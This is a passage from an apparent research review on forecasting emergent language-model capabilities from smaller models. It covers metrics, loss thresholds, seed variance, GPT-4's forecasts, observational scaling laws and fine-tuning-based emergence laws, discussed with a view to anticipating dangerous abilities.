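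Jason Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, replied that exact match is often what people care about. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but it is still wrong, and any partial credit for it would be arbitrary. Wei agreed that a smooth metric would be very valuable if it could predict a larger model's exact-match score, but he had seen no substantial evidence that it could. On one task he cited, which involves converting text from the phonetic alphabet, the loss itself bends sharply. On some other tasks, models get worse as they grow and then suddenly improve, so extending the curve from smaller models would wrongly predict further decline.

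The computer scientist Boaz Barak took a position between the two sides in Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking*. He compared a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jump gets gradually higher with training, while the chance of clearing the hurdle rises from almost nothing to near certainty over a short period. A coach who measured the height of the jump could predict success. But Barak doubted that researchers could always find a similar measure for a complicated task, because they often don't know how to break the task into simpler parts until somebody has solved it.

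Success at many dangerous tasks is closer to all-or-nothing than to gradual. Suppose an attack on a computer network takes 20 steps and fails if any one of them fails. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will succeed in about 1% of its attempts. At 95% per step it will succeed in 36%, and at 99% in 82%. In real attacks, a failed step is not always fatal, since the model can try again or a person can repair it. Still, safety depends on how often the whole attack works, and partial credit is useful mainly for predicting this.

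Such a prediction would magnify small errors. With $k$ steps, a small percentage error in $p$ becomes a percentage error about $k$ times as large in the chance of overall success. A forecaster who expects 95% per step when the true rate is 97% is off by only two percentage points, but will predict a 36% success rate for the 20-step attack when the true rate is 54%.

### A threshold in the loss

Scoring doesn't appear to explain every jump. Alex Tamkin, a researcher at Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that some jumps remain under a smooth metric, even on tasks with a single step. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found the same in a larger experiment, reported in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*.

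"Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective" compared more than 30 models, all trained on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, by pretraining loss instead of size. A small model trained on a lot of text can reach the same loss as a larger one trained on less, and models with equal losses got about the same scores on 12 tests. On eight of the tests, such as reading comprehension, scores improved from the beginning. On the other four, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then climbed gradually. These four were MMLU and C-Eval, which are collections of exam questions in English and Chinese respectively, and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of math word problems.

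Du and colleagues repeated the analysis of the exam questions with two smooth metrics. One was the probability the model gave to the right option, which also began to rise only at a loss of about 2.2. The other was the *Brier score*, which Schaeffer and colleagues had used to make LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappear. For each question, it adds up the squared differences between the probabilities the model gives and the truth:

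$$B=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j}\left(y_{ij}-\hat y_{ij}\right)^2.$$

Here $n$ is the number of questions, $\hat y_{ij}$ is the probability the model gives to option $j$ of question $i$, and $y_{ij}$ is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. Lower scores are better.

The Brier score did improve before the threshold, but a model can improve its score without learning any answers. On a test with four equally common answers, a model that is always certain of option A scores 1.5, while one that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75. Du and colleagues therefore counted only scores below 0.75 as progress, and those appeared only once the loss had passed the threshold. They suspected that the smooth LaMDA curves had the same flaw and that only the largest LaMDA model had really beaten guessing, but to conclude this they had to assume how Schaeffer and colleagues had scaled the scores.

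The evidence is weaker for arithmetic. Du and colleagues scored the word problems only by exact match, so the argument about digits might still explain that threshold.

Could a company use such a threshold to forecast? If it knew that an ability appears at a loss of $\eta$, and that loss depends on size as $L(N)=E+(N_0/N)^{\alpha}$, where $E$ is the floor and $N_0$ a fitted constant, it could calculate the size needed:

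$$N=N_0\,(\eta-E)^{-1/\alpha}.$$

The difficulty is finding $\eta$. Du and colleagues trained 28 of their models, with up to 6 billion parameters, on relatively little text (at most 500 billion tokens). All 28 scored close to chance on the exams and the word problems. A laboratory with only those models would have seen flat scores on all four tests and couldn't have told whether they would start to rise at a loss of 2.2, at 1.8 or never. The value 2.2 also applies only to this training text and this way of dividing it into tokens, because losses measured on different text aren't comparable.

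The experiment suggests that training a small model for an unusually long time may give a company early warning of an ability before it appears in a large one. A model with only 1.5 billion parameters also crossed the threshold after training on enough text. Its whole training run used about an eighteenth as much computing power as that of the largest model, which had 32 billion parameters, based on a rough estimate that multiplies parameters by tokens.

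### Runs that differ only by chance

Studies of emergent abilities usually train one model of each size and treat its score as typical. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models hundreds of times to see how much the results varied. In their addition experiment, they trained 200 models of each size, differing only in random seed, on sums with numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. To make it possible for the models to add numbers longer than those in training, the researchers had them write the digits in reverse order and marked each digit's position.

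At many sizes, some models had learned a method that worked on longer numbers, while the rest had mostly failed. The most common score jumped suddenly at a certain size, but the share of models that got more than 20% of the sums right rose gradually with size.

There was one real threshold. Single-layer models never managed the longer sums, however wide the researchers made them. The first highly successful runs appeared abruptly, at three layers in one set of experiments. The most common score jumped only at a larger size, so a laboratory that trained just one model of each size would probably have put the threshold too high.

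Zhao and colleagues also tested whether exact-match scoring had produced the two groups. They replaced it with a smooth metric, the highest loss on any token in the answer, and still found two groups. So Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation is not enough for this task. Wei and colleagues' account also needs revising, because a model's size determines how likely it is to learn the skill rather than simply whether it does.

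The shape of the curve can also depend on the random seed. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes two measures that BIG-Bench's creators proposed for such curves, one that is high when performance improves steadily with model size and one that is high when it jumps. On a counting task, Zhao and colleagues found that models trained with one seed improved almost in a straight line, while models trained with another jumped, with the same data and settings. A study with only one of these seeds could have concluded that counting is emergent or that it isn't, depending on which seed it used.

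Training a large language model hundreds of times would be far too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5, an openly available model, replaced part of its last layers with random numbers and trained it further on news articles mixed with MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. When 10% of the text was MMLU, the copies of the 500-million-parameter version split into two groups. One group scored near zero because its models didn't answer in the required form, while the other scored at least 25%, the level expected from guessing. With the same mixture, all 80 copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter version scored around 25% or higher.

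This result suggests that part of the improvement in some MMLU jumps may come from learning how to answer multiple-choice questions. It also shows a weakness of monitoring only the general loss, because the training losses of the 80 runs were distributed smoothly around a single peak, with no sign of two groups.

Larger models aren't always more predictable. In a third experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained models to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" The training examples fitted both the correct rule of English grammar and a simpler rule based on word order. The researchers then used new sentences to test which rule each model had learned. Models with three layers scored around 70%, apparently without applying either rule consistently. Nearly all those with six layers did much better or much worse, with most scoring 100% and some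 scoring zero. Someone who had tested only the smaller models might have predicted a modest improvement and missed this split.

### Attention patterns in Pythia

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* found that success depended on the seed and offers an explanation. The researchers used Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size. In one test, the model was given a sequence of numbers, followed by the same sequence without its last number, and had to supply the missing number. Every model that failed had fewer than 160 million parameters. The models that succeeded learned the task at different points in training, with larger models learning it earlier on average.

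The researchers also tracked the probability that a model assigned to the correct number, a smooth metric. It stayed very low for most of early training, then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints. This metric gave almost no warning of the jump, although others might detect progress inside the model earlier.

The jump came when the model learned which earlier tokens to use. Transformers, the type of model behind nearly all current chatbots, contain many *attention heads*, which control how much the model draws on each earlier token. To repeat a sequence, some heads have to pick out the matching place in the first copy. The researchers copied the attention patterns from the first checkpoint that could do the task into the checkpoint before it, which could not. Changing a small number of heads restored most of the missing performance, so the earlier checkpoint mainly lacked the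 right attention patterns.

In separate experiments on artificial puzzles, models with more heads learned faster. The researchers think each head searches separately for a useful pattern, so more heads give a model more chances to find one. That would explain why luck matters and why it matters less in larger models. But all the Pythia models in the study were small and the tasks were elementary, so it isn't clear whether skills such as finding software flaws appear in the same way.

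### What one small run can tell a forecaster

Suppose the share of training runs that learn some dangerous skill rises steadily with model size, from 20% at a small size to 50% at a medium size and 80% at a large one. A laboratory that trains one model of each size has a 64% chance of seeing a clean jump, with failure below some size and success from that size up. The jump is as likely to appear at the medium size as at the large one. A second laboratory using the same method could easily find that the skill begins at a different size, even if both measured correctly.

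A single failed run therefore says very little. If $n$ runs all fail, the highest success rate that is still consistent with them, at the usual 95% confidence level, is

$$q=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Runs, all of which fail | Highest plausible success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 200 | 1.5% |

A single success is much more informative, because it proves that a model of that size can learn the skill. Larger models trained in the same way will probably learn it too, but in Zhao and colleagues' counting task, the average score fell over some ranges of size because fewer runs succeeded. A safety team looking for early signs of a dangerous ability should therefore train several small models and focus on the best one, since an average can hide its success. If a small model costs a thousandth as much to train as the large one, ten runs add 1% to the bill.

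Zhao and colleagues recommend separately forecasting the chance that a run will succeed and how well a successful run will perform. Nobody knows how much results vary by chance in the biggest models, because no company trains one dozens of times. The large run will also produce only one result for each ability, so a company could test the reliability of its forecasts only by making them for many abilities.

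## GPT-4 and the prediction of large models' scores from small ones

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known attempt so far to forecast a large model's performance from small models. Before GPT-4 had finished training, OpenAI predicted its final loss and its score on part of a programming test. Researchers have since tried similar methods on many other tests, with mixed results.

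### What OpenAI predicted

To forecast the loss, OpenAI trained small models in the same way as GPT-4, with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power, and fitted a power law:

$$L(C)=aC^{b}+c.$$

$C$ is computing power, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are fitted constants. The exponent $b$ is negative, so the loss falls towards the floor $c$ as computing power grows. The researchers measured the loss on OpenAI's own code, which was not in the training data. They made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using results from the run, and it was very accurate.

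They also forecast an ability. HumanEval is a set of 164 programming problems, and a model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. Using models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, OpenAI found that pass rates roughly followed

$$-\,\text{mean}\left[\ln(\text{pass rate})\right]=\alpha C^{-k},$$

where $\alpha$ and $k$ are constants. Suppose a small model solves every problem in 10% of its attempts, so that the left side is 2.3, and suppose each tenfold increase in computing power halves that number. The pass rate then rises to 32%, 56% and finally 75% after a thousandfold increase.

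OpenAI recorded its forecasts before training ended, using only information it had before training began. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The forecast for the third-easiest group, the only one the company published as a graph, was very accurate. The other forecasts were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

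Because OpenAI fixed these forecasts in advance, they are better evidence than most of the studies that followed. But the company chose the test and scored the results itself, and it did not disclose GPT-4's size or training compute, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculation. The forecast was also for the average logarithm of the pass rate, which can stay the same while the overall pass rate changes. For example, two problems with pass rates of 50% each have the same average logarithm as two with rates of 25% and 100%, but the overall pass rate is 50% in the first case and 62.5% in the second.

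OpenAI's formula uses the logarithm of a model's pass rate, which is undefined when the rate is zero. The researchers could therefore use only problems that every small model solved at least once in a large number of attempts. The problems they left out matter most for safety, because the formula can't forecast a dangerous ability that the small models have never shown.

### Scores that change direction

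OpenAI also reported a task on which extrapolation would have failed. In *Hindsight neglect*, a model is given the odds and outcome of a person's bet and must judge whether the person was right to take it. The correct answer depends only on the odds, but the outcome suggests the wrong answer because the test questions use good bets that lost and bad bets that won. Larger models had done worse than smaller ones on this task until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

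Researchers call it *inverse scaling* when scores fall as models get larger, and *U-shaped scaling* when scores fall and then recover. One possible explanation is that medium-sized models learn a shortcut, such as judging a bet by its result, and only larger ones learn the intended task. The usual formulas can't predict the recovery because they describe curves that only rise or only fall. A company that saw a dangerous ability weaken across its small models would therefore have little reason to assume the large one was safe.

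### From computing power to loss to score

Many forecasters now predict a test score in two steps, first predicting the model's loss and then predicting the score from that loss. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared this method with predicting scores directly from model size and the amount of training data. The direct predictions were off by more than 30 percentage points on average, and the two-step predictions by about 4.

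The first step applies the formula for model size and data from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* to the *task loss*, which is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to the correct answers on one particular test.

The second step converts the task loss into a score with an S-shaped curve:

$$\text{score}(L)=b+\frac{a}{1+e^{k(L-L_0)}}.$$

Here $b$ is the score from guessing, $a$ is the difference between that and the top score, $L_0$ is the loss at the middle of the curve, and $k$ is the curve's steepness. A weak model has a high loss and can only guess. As loss falls, the score rises until the model gets nearly everything right.

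Bhagia and colleagues fitted both curves to 16 small models, with four sizes between 190 million and 1.3 billion parameters and four lengths of training for each size. They then predicted the scores of two OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Training the larger one took about 200 times as much computing power as the small model that used the most, and the 16 small models together took less than 1% as much as the two large ones. On four of the eight tests, the predictions for both large models were within 2 percentage points of the actual scores.

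The table shows the errors for the 7-billion-parameter model on five of the tests, as percentages of the true value. For the second column, the researchers put the model's actual loss into the S-shaped curve to isolate the error in that step.

| Test | Error in predicting the loss | Error in converting loss to score | Error in the final forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.3% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| HellaSwag | 0.3% | 1.1% | 1.4% |
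| CommonsenseQA | 11.7% | 1.0% | 4.2% |
| OpenBookQA | 1.3% | 8.2% | 10.6% |
| ARC-Challenge | 7.0% | 7.6% | 16.9% |

Errors in the predicted loss distort score forecasts most where the S-shaped curve is steepest, so forecasts are least reliable where scores are rising fastest. In an invented four-option test with $b=25\%$, $a=75\%$, $k=10$ and $L_0=1$, predicting a loss of 1.00 when the true loss is 0.95, near the middle of the curve, makes the score forecast 9 points too low. Near the bottom, predicting 1.50 when the true loss is 1.45 makes it only 0.3 points too low.

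The second step has its own errors, especially when all the small models score near the level of guessing, as 28 of Du and colleagues' models did on exam questions. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the first step predicted too high a loss and the second too low a score. Together, these errors made the forecast underestimate the large model, which is worse than overestimating it when the ability is dangerous.

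Bhagia and colleagues suggest judging in advance which forecasts to trust by how much a small model's results fluctuate between its last ten checkpoints. Across ten tests, including two they had left out of the main analysis as too noisy, the fluctuation in the loss had a correlation of 0.82 with the error in the second step. But this depends heavily on one very noisy test, Winogrande, without which the correlation in their published figures falls to about 0.3.

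A better formula can reduce the error in the first step. *Skaling* (2026) introduces one that predicted the losses of 112 high-compute training runs from lower-compute ones with an average error of 0.6%, about a quarter of the standard formula's error. The whole procedure also works well when the gap in computing power is smaller. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026), a model with 7.4 billion parameters matched the predicted curves for both loss and test scores. It used 8 times as much computing power as the largest run used for the forecast, compared with a thousandfold gap in OpenAI's forecast.

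### The wrong answers matter too

Even a perfect forecast of a model's loss on the right answers would not be enough to predict its score on a multiple-choice test. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) explains why. Rylan Schaeffer, who led the study, had earlier argued that sharp metrics create many apparent jumps. The study traces the calculation from loss to score on 12 multiple-choice tests and five model families.

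Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 0.4 and the three wrong ones 0.2 each. It chooses correctly. If it gives one wrong option 0.5 instead, it chooses that one, although its loss on the right answer is exactly the same. A model can even improve its loss and lose the point. If the probability of the right answer doubles from 2% to 4% as the model grows, but that of a tempting wrong answer rises from 1% to 6%, the model's answer changes from right to wrong. (These probabilities are low because most of the probability goes to text that isn't one of the options.)

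To measure how much predictability this costs, Schaeffer and colleagues calculated, for every question, the correlation between the models' results and their computing power. For about 90% of the questions in ARC-Challenge, the logarithm of the right answer's probability had a correlation above 0.75. They then divided that probability by the total given to all the options:

$$p_{\text{relative}}=\frac{p(\text{right option})}{\sum_j p(\text{option }j)}.$$

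The share of questions above 0.75 fell to 40%, and it fell further with accuracy, which counts only whether the model chose correctly. The Brier score is a smooth metric, but it didn't reverse the drop, because it also depends on the probabilities the model gives the wrong options. So a smooth metric can remove a jump from a graph without making the result easier to forecast.

Using more questions doesn't solve the problem either, because these shifts may not cancel out. A shift in probability between two wrong options changes the score only if one of them is close to overtaking the right answer. Schaeffer and colleagues propose forecasting the probability of each wrong option on each question. They found that the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together as models grow, which is encouraging. But even when the probability of the right option was the same, the probability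 of the wrong ones could differ by several orders of magnitude.

### How many tasks follow a simple curve

A few successful forecasts are weak evidence of how well the methods would do on a new test. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined how scores on 46 tasks from an earlier study changed as the loss fell. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 tasks (39%). On the other 28, they got worse, changed direction, fluctuated too much, showed no trend or rose suddenly.

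This figure is often useful as a warning, but it doesn't measure how often advance forecasts succeed. Lourie and colleagues counted a task as predictable if its existing results lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. They counted S-shaped rises as failures because such curves are hard to extrapolate. The two-step method can sometimes extrapolate them if the small models cover enough of the curve. The 46 tasks also came from a single study, so another set of tasks could give a different percentage.

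Their other findings are harder to dismiss. The apparent trend can depend on the text researchers use to measure loss. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a short description, models trained on two collections of web text followed the same curve when the researchers measured loss on ordinary web pages. When they measured it on computer code, one collection looked much better than the other. On another task, switching from web pages to code reversed which collection looked better.

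Two laboratories can also get different trends on the same test. In one study, scores on CommonsenseQA rose steadily as the loss fell, while in another they changed direction. The second study gave the models fewer answer choices and also differed in other parts of its setup. Another test, BoolQ, seemed to have no trend in one study because the models were too similar.

Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, blame much of this disagreement on how researchers ask the questions. They tried three formats on MMLU and measured how much of the variation in the models' loss computing power explained:

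- When models had to answer with a letter, it explained 28%, and the best model scored 82.0%.
- When models instead had to continue the question with the text of the answer, without seeing a list of options, it explained 68%, but the best score was only 57.7%.
- A combined format, in which models saw the list and had to give both the letter and the text, came close to the better figure on both counts, with 61% and 81.3%.

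With the combined format, Held and colleagues could predict MMLU accuracy from loss even for Llama 3, Qwen 3 and OLMo 2, model families they had not used to fit the curve. So testers can make some scores more predictable by changing the format, but they can't do this for every capability, since an attacker will use whatever format works best. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still treats reliable prediction of task scores as an unsolved problem, and tries replacing fixed formulas with a forecaster that learns from past training runs.

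### Small models need more tuning

Some forecasts fail because of the small models they are based on. Before training a model, researchers choose its *hyperparameters*, settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step. Bad settings can make a model look much weaker than others of its size. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested how much this affects forecasts. They fitted a scaling law to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and used it to predict the losses of models with up to 268 million.

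At each model size, they tried several combinations of settings and kept the best one, and they varied how many combinations they tried. With 4 combinations per size, no scaling law was visible. With 16, they still couldn't estimate one reliably. A law appeared at 64, but it predicted larger models poorly and became accurate only at 256. Other choices that researchers often argue about, such as which parameters to count, made little difference.

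Small models are much harder to tune. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of random combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. The chance that at least one of four random tries comes that close is therefore

$$1-(1-0.079)^4\approx 28\%$$

for the small model and 73% for the larger one. The small model needs about 16 tries to reach the same 73%. A laboratory that makes four tries at every size will tend to underestimate its smallest models most, which makes the benefit of size look greater than it is.

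Fortunately, small models take little compute to train. A single run with a billion parameters uses about as much as 65,000 runs with 4 million. But thorough tuning doesn't make distant forecasts reliable. Lourie and colleagues repeated the fit with independent sets of runs, and the resulting curves were close together near the data but spread apart further out. The main reason was the floor in the formula. Small models' losses are far above the floor, so they provide little information about it, yet it largely determines the loss of a very large model.

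The 2026 experiments also depend on the training data staying the same. As in Du and colleagues' experiment, models trained on the same data to the same loss tend to have the same abilities, so a forecast of loss is useful even when nobody can forecast the abilities directly. This relationship no longer holds once the data change. AI companies often change their data between generations, so results from small models may not apply to the next generation's large model.

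### Comparing a model with an expert

Loss on general text is measured over all kinds of text, most of which has nothing to do with any particular ability. A test score is specific to an ability, but may stay near the level of guessing until a model is quite capable. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, try to combine the advantages of both. They give a model a problem with an expert's written solution, and measure how well the model predicts each token of the solution from the text before it. A model that can't solve the problem may still assign high probability to the crucial steps when given the steps before them.

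Each proxy metric is a weighted average over the tokens of the solution:

$$\Phi=\frac{\sum_t w_t m_t}{\sum_t w_t}.$$

For example, $m_t$ may be 1 if the expert's token is among the model's five most likely tokens and 0 otherwise, and the weight $w_t$ may be larger for rare words. Ten measurements and eight ways of weighting them gave 80 metrics to choose from.

Patel and colleagues first used combinations of these metrics to rank 18 models on hard tests in mathematics, science and programming. They chose each combination using four tests and checked it on two others. Its ranking correlated with the true one at 0.81, compared with 0.36 for a ranking by loss on web text. They then trained tiny models on 25 collections of text to predict which collection would produce the best billion-parameter model. One proxy metric put more than 85% of pairs of collections in the right order, using models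 that took about a hundred-thousandth as much computing power as the large one. Judging the tiny models by their test scores took about 10,000 times more computing power to match that accuracy.

The experiment closest to a capability forecast used checkpoints of a single model, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3. The researchers used its first 80,000 training steps to predict its scores on ten tests at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as far into training. The average error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from loss and 5.5 for forecasts from computing power.

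The errors behind these averages varied widely between tests. On HellaSwag, the proxy forecast was off by 0.3 points and the loss forecast by 9.4. On ARC-Easy, a simpler set of science questions, the proxy forecast was off by 4.9 points and the loss forecast by 0.1. The proxy was the best of the three methods on five of the ten tests, and no single metric worked best on all of them. The researchers haven't yet shown that the method can forecast from one model size to another, or that it works on *agentic* tasks, in which a model takes many actions towards a goal. The method also requires an expert's solution, so to test for a dangerous ability, someone must already know how to do the dangerous thing and be willing to write it down.

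### Learning from everybody's models

A laboratory has only a few models of its own to extrapolate from, but the public can test hundreds of models from different developers. Comparing these models by computing power works badly because some developers get much better performance from the same amount. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) instead compare the models by their scores on standard tests.

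They collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on eight tests, including MMLU and HumanEval. A standard statistical method, principal component analysis, reduced these to three numbers per model that kept about 97% of the variation. The first number alone, a kind of general ability, accounted for nearly 80%. If $S_m$ stands for the three numbers of model $m$, the method assumes that

$$S_m=\theta_f\log C_m+\nu_f,\qquad \sigma^{-1}(Y_m)=\beta^{\top}S_m+\alpha.$$

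In the first equation, ability grows with the logarithm of computing power $C_m$. The growth rate $\theta_f$ and starting point $\nu_f$ differ between families. The second equation is the same for all families and uses an S-shaped curve $\sigma$ to convert ability into the score $Y_m$ on a harder task.

Ruan and colleagues applied this to tasks that Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent, fitting the curve to weaker models and testing it on stronger ones. The typical error was about 10 percentage points on two-digit multiplication and 11 on three-digit subtraction, compared with 35 and 25 for a curve based on computing power alone. Part of the reason is that 77 models fill in the gaps between the few sizes of a single family, so what looks like a jump between two neighbouring points can turn out to be a steep but continuous rise.

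They also predicted how well GPT-4 would do as an agent, using data only from models that had scored much lower. On AgentBench, a collection of agent tasks, the typical error for GPT-4 and another strong model was about 1.5 points. Programming ability was especially useful for predicting agent performance.

GPT-4 already existed when "Observational Scaling Laws" predicted its scores from smaller models, but the paper also led to a prospective test. In May 2024, the researchers published their fitted curves and promised to check them against newer models after four months. By September, 20 such models were available, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, and the curves accurately predicted their results on the emergent tasks. This is one of the few prospective tests in the field that cover many models.

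The forecasts are of limited use as warnings, because the method needs the new model's scores on the standard tests, which a company can't obtain until it has at least partly trained the model. It could estimate the scores beforehand with the first equation, but that adds another source of error, and a new family of models has no fitted line to extend. The method is better suited to deciding which finished models need an expensive test of a dangerous ability.

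Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, ask a different question: how high a score can developers reach with a given amount of pretraining, once they have applied the best post-training of the day? They used about 5,000 existing test results and tested more than 2,000 further models themselves. For each of six tests, they fitted a boundary that 98% of models should stay below:

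$$q(C)=y_0+\frac{A}{1+e^{-(a+b\log_{10}C)}}.$$

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the boundaries lasted by fitting them to models from one period and checking them on models from the next. On four of the six tests, the share of new models below the boundary stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. Even an error that small matters for safety, because only 2% of models should exceed the boundary. An error of 2 points can mean that twice as many do, and those are the models a safety team worries about. Each check also extended only about three months ahead and covered only amounts of computing power that earlier models had already used. Averaged over all six tests, the error was 2.2 points, a modest improvement on the 3.6 points for a flat boundary that ignored computing power.

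Mathematics was the main exception. On a set of hard competition problems, newer models kept exceeding the boundary as post-training improved. The researchers estimated that the best score a 13-billion-parameter model could reach rose from 3% at the start of their data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU that relies more on knowledge, it rose only from 15% to 52%, and larger models kept a clear advantage. A company that had concluded from the early results that models of this size couldn't do hard mathematics would have been wrong within a few years.

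## Forecasting an ability that small models do not yet show

OpenAI could forecast GPT-4's pass rates only on problems that its small models solved at least occasionally. A safety team may face a harder case, in which all its models score no better than guessing on a test of a dangerous ability. Those scores would look the same whether the ability would appear in the next model or never. Three teams have tried to get more information out of such models. One fine-tuned them, one let them try each problem up to 100,000 times, and one separated easy questions from hard ones.

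### Fine-tuning moves the jump

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) observed in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that fine-tuning on a task can bring a model above chance when it is still too weak to get there from a few solved examples in its prompt. With more fine-tuning examples, even weaker models could do the task. The amount of fine-tuning a small model needs may therefore indicate how far it is from doing the task without fine-tuning.

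They used OpenLLaMA, a family of openly available models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, and compared the models by pretraining loss. The procedure was:

1. Take six to nine checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter model, which all score close to chance when prompted.
2. Fine-tune each checkpoint on random samples of the training examples, from the full set down to a few hundred.
3. For each number of examples, find the loss at which scores begin to rise.
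4. Extend this trend down to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt, which gives the loss at which a larger model should jump without fine-tuning.

They fitted the last two steps together, using

$$\text{score}=A\max\left(E(D)-L,\,0\right)+B,\qquad E(D)=k(\ln D)^{\alpha}+C.$$

Here $L$ is the model's pretraining loss, $B$ is the score from guessing, and $A$ is how fast scores rise after the jump. $E(D)$ is the loss at which the jump comes after fine-tuning on $D$ examples, and its formula is called the *emergence law*. With invented values of $k=0.01$, $\alpha=2$ and $C=1.8$, the jump comes at a loss of 2.53 with 5,000 examples and 2.19 with 500. With only the five examples in a prompt, the jump comes at 1.83, so a model has to be much better to show the ability from a prompt than after fine-tuning.

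Snell and colleagues tested the method on MMLU, GSM8K (math word problems), CommonsenseQA and CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical). The larger OpenLLaMA models had already shown a jump in performance on all four, so the forecasts could be checked against known results. They counted a forecast as successful if it came within 0.1 of the true loss.

| Test | Forecast loss at the jump | 90% range | Actual loss | Furthest reach in computing power |
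|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.855 | 1.825 to 1.869 | 1.814 | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 2.006 | 1.813 to 2.003 | 1.984 | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | 1.769 | 1.712 to 1.804 | 1.833 | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.830 | 1.781 to 1.843 | 1.827 | 1.9 times |

All four forecasts passed, but 0.1 is a generous margin. In Meta's LLaMA 2 family, the loss fell by 0.1 between the models with 13 and 34 billion parameters, so a forecast could pass and still be off by a factor of 2.6 in the model size needed. The 90% ranges contained the true value on only two of the four tests. On CoLA, the jump came at a higher loss than any in the range, which is the dangerous kind of error because the ability appeared in a weaker model than forecast.

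The test was also retrospective. The researchers compared several versions of the emergence law on these same four tests, and the one they preferred generally did best. The "actual" loss at the jump comes from one training run per model size. With other seeds, the jump might have come at a different point, as it did for the Pythia models in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*.

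Nobody knows exactly why fine-tuning moves the jump. Giving the model five examples in the prompt instead of none made no real difference on MMLU, while even a very restricted change to the model's parameters moved the jump about as far as full fine-tuning. Snell and colleagues leave open whether fine-tuning brings out an existing ability or speeds up the learning of a new one. Zhao and colleagues' experiments with Qwen2.5 suggest that, on multiple-choice tests, the model may partly be learning to answer in the required form.

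The fine-tuned small models may matter more for safety than the forecast does. If a few thousand examples make a small model competent at something dangerous, anyone who can fine-tune the model can already use it for that, even if it does badly when only prompted. Some safety tests include fine-tuning for this reason.

### How far ahead a factor of four is

Snell and colleagues repeated each forecast without the last one, two, three or four checkpoints to find out how early the method could have given a warning. The reach in the table compares the computing power of the first model to show the jump with that of the best model used in the earliest successful forecast.

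Ten of these 16 shortened forecasts missed by more than 0.1. On GSM8K, the forecast failed with three checkpoints missing but succeeded with four missing, and the figure of 3.9 comes from that success. In seven of the ten failures, nearly all the values that were plausible under the method were at least 0.5 away from the truth, which is twice the 0.25 difference in loss between the 7- and 70-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA 2. A company relying on the method would have had no easy way to tell the good forecasts from the bad ones.

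How much warning would the best results give? Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a set of estimates from a research group that tracks the industry, puts the growth in computing power used to train leading language models at 5 times per year since 2020. At that rate, a factor of 4 takes

$$12\times\frac{\ln 4}{\ln 5}\approx 10\text{ months},$$

and the factor of 1.9 for CommonsenseQA takes less than five.

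A new generation of models can be a much bigger step. OpenAI has historically used about 100 times more computing power for each whole-number version of GPT than for the one before, with GPT-5 as an exception, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)*. A laboratory that could fine-tune only the previous generation could forecast over the first factor of 4 in computing power, but not over the remaining factor of 25.

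The company could get closer by fine-tuning early checkpoints of the new model. A checkpoint a quarter of the way through training has used a quarter of the computing power, so the finished model is just within the method's best reach. But the company would already have spent a quarter of its budget, and if the ability appeared halfway through the run, the warning would come only shortly before that.

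It is also unclear whether the factor of 4 applies to today's models. The longest-range MMLU forecast used models trained with about $10^{22}$ operations. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took about $5\times10^{26}$, or 50,000 times as many. Loss falls more slowly as models grow, so an error of 0.1 in the loss would mean a larger error in computing power at that scale.

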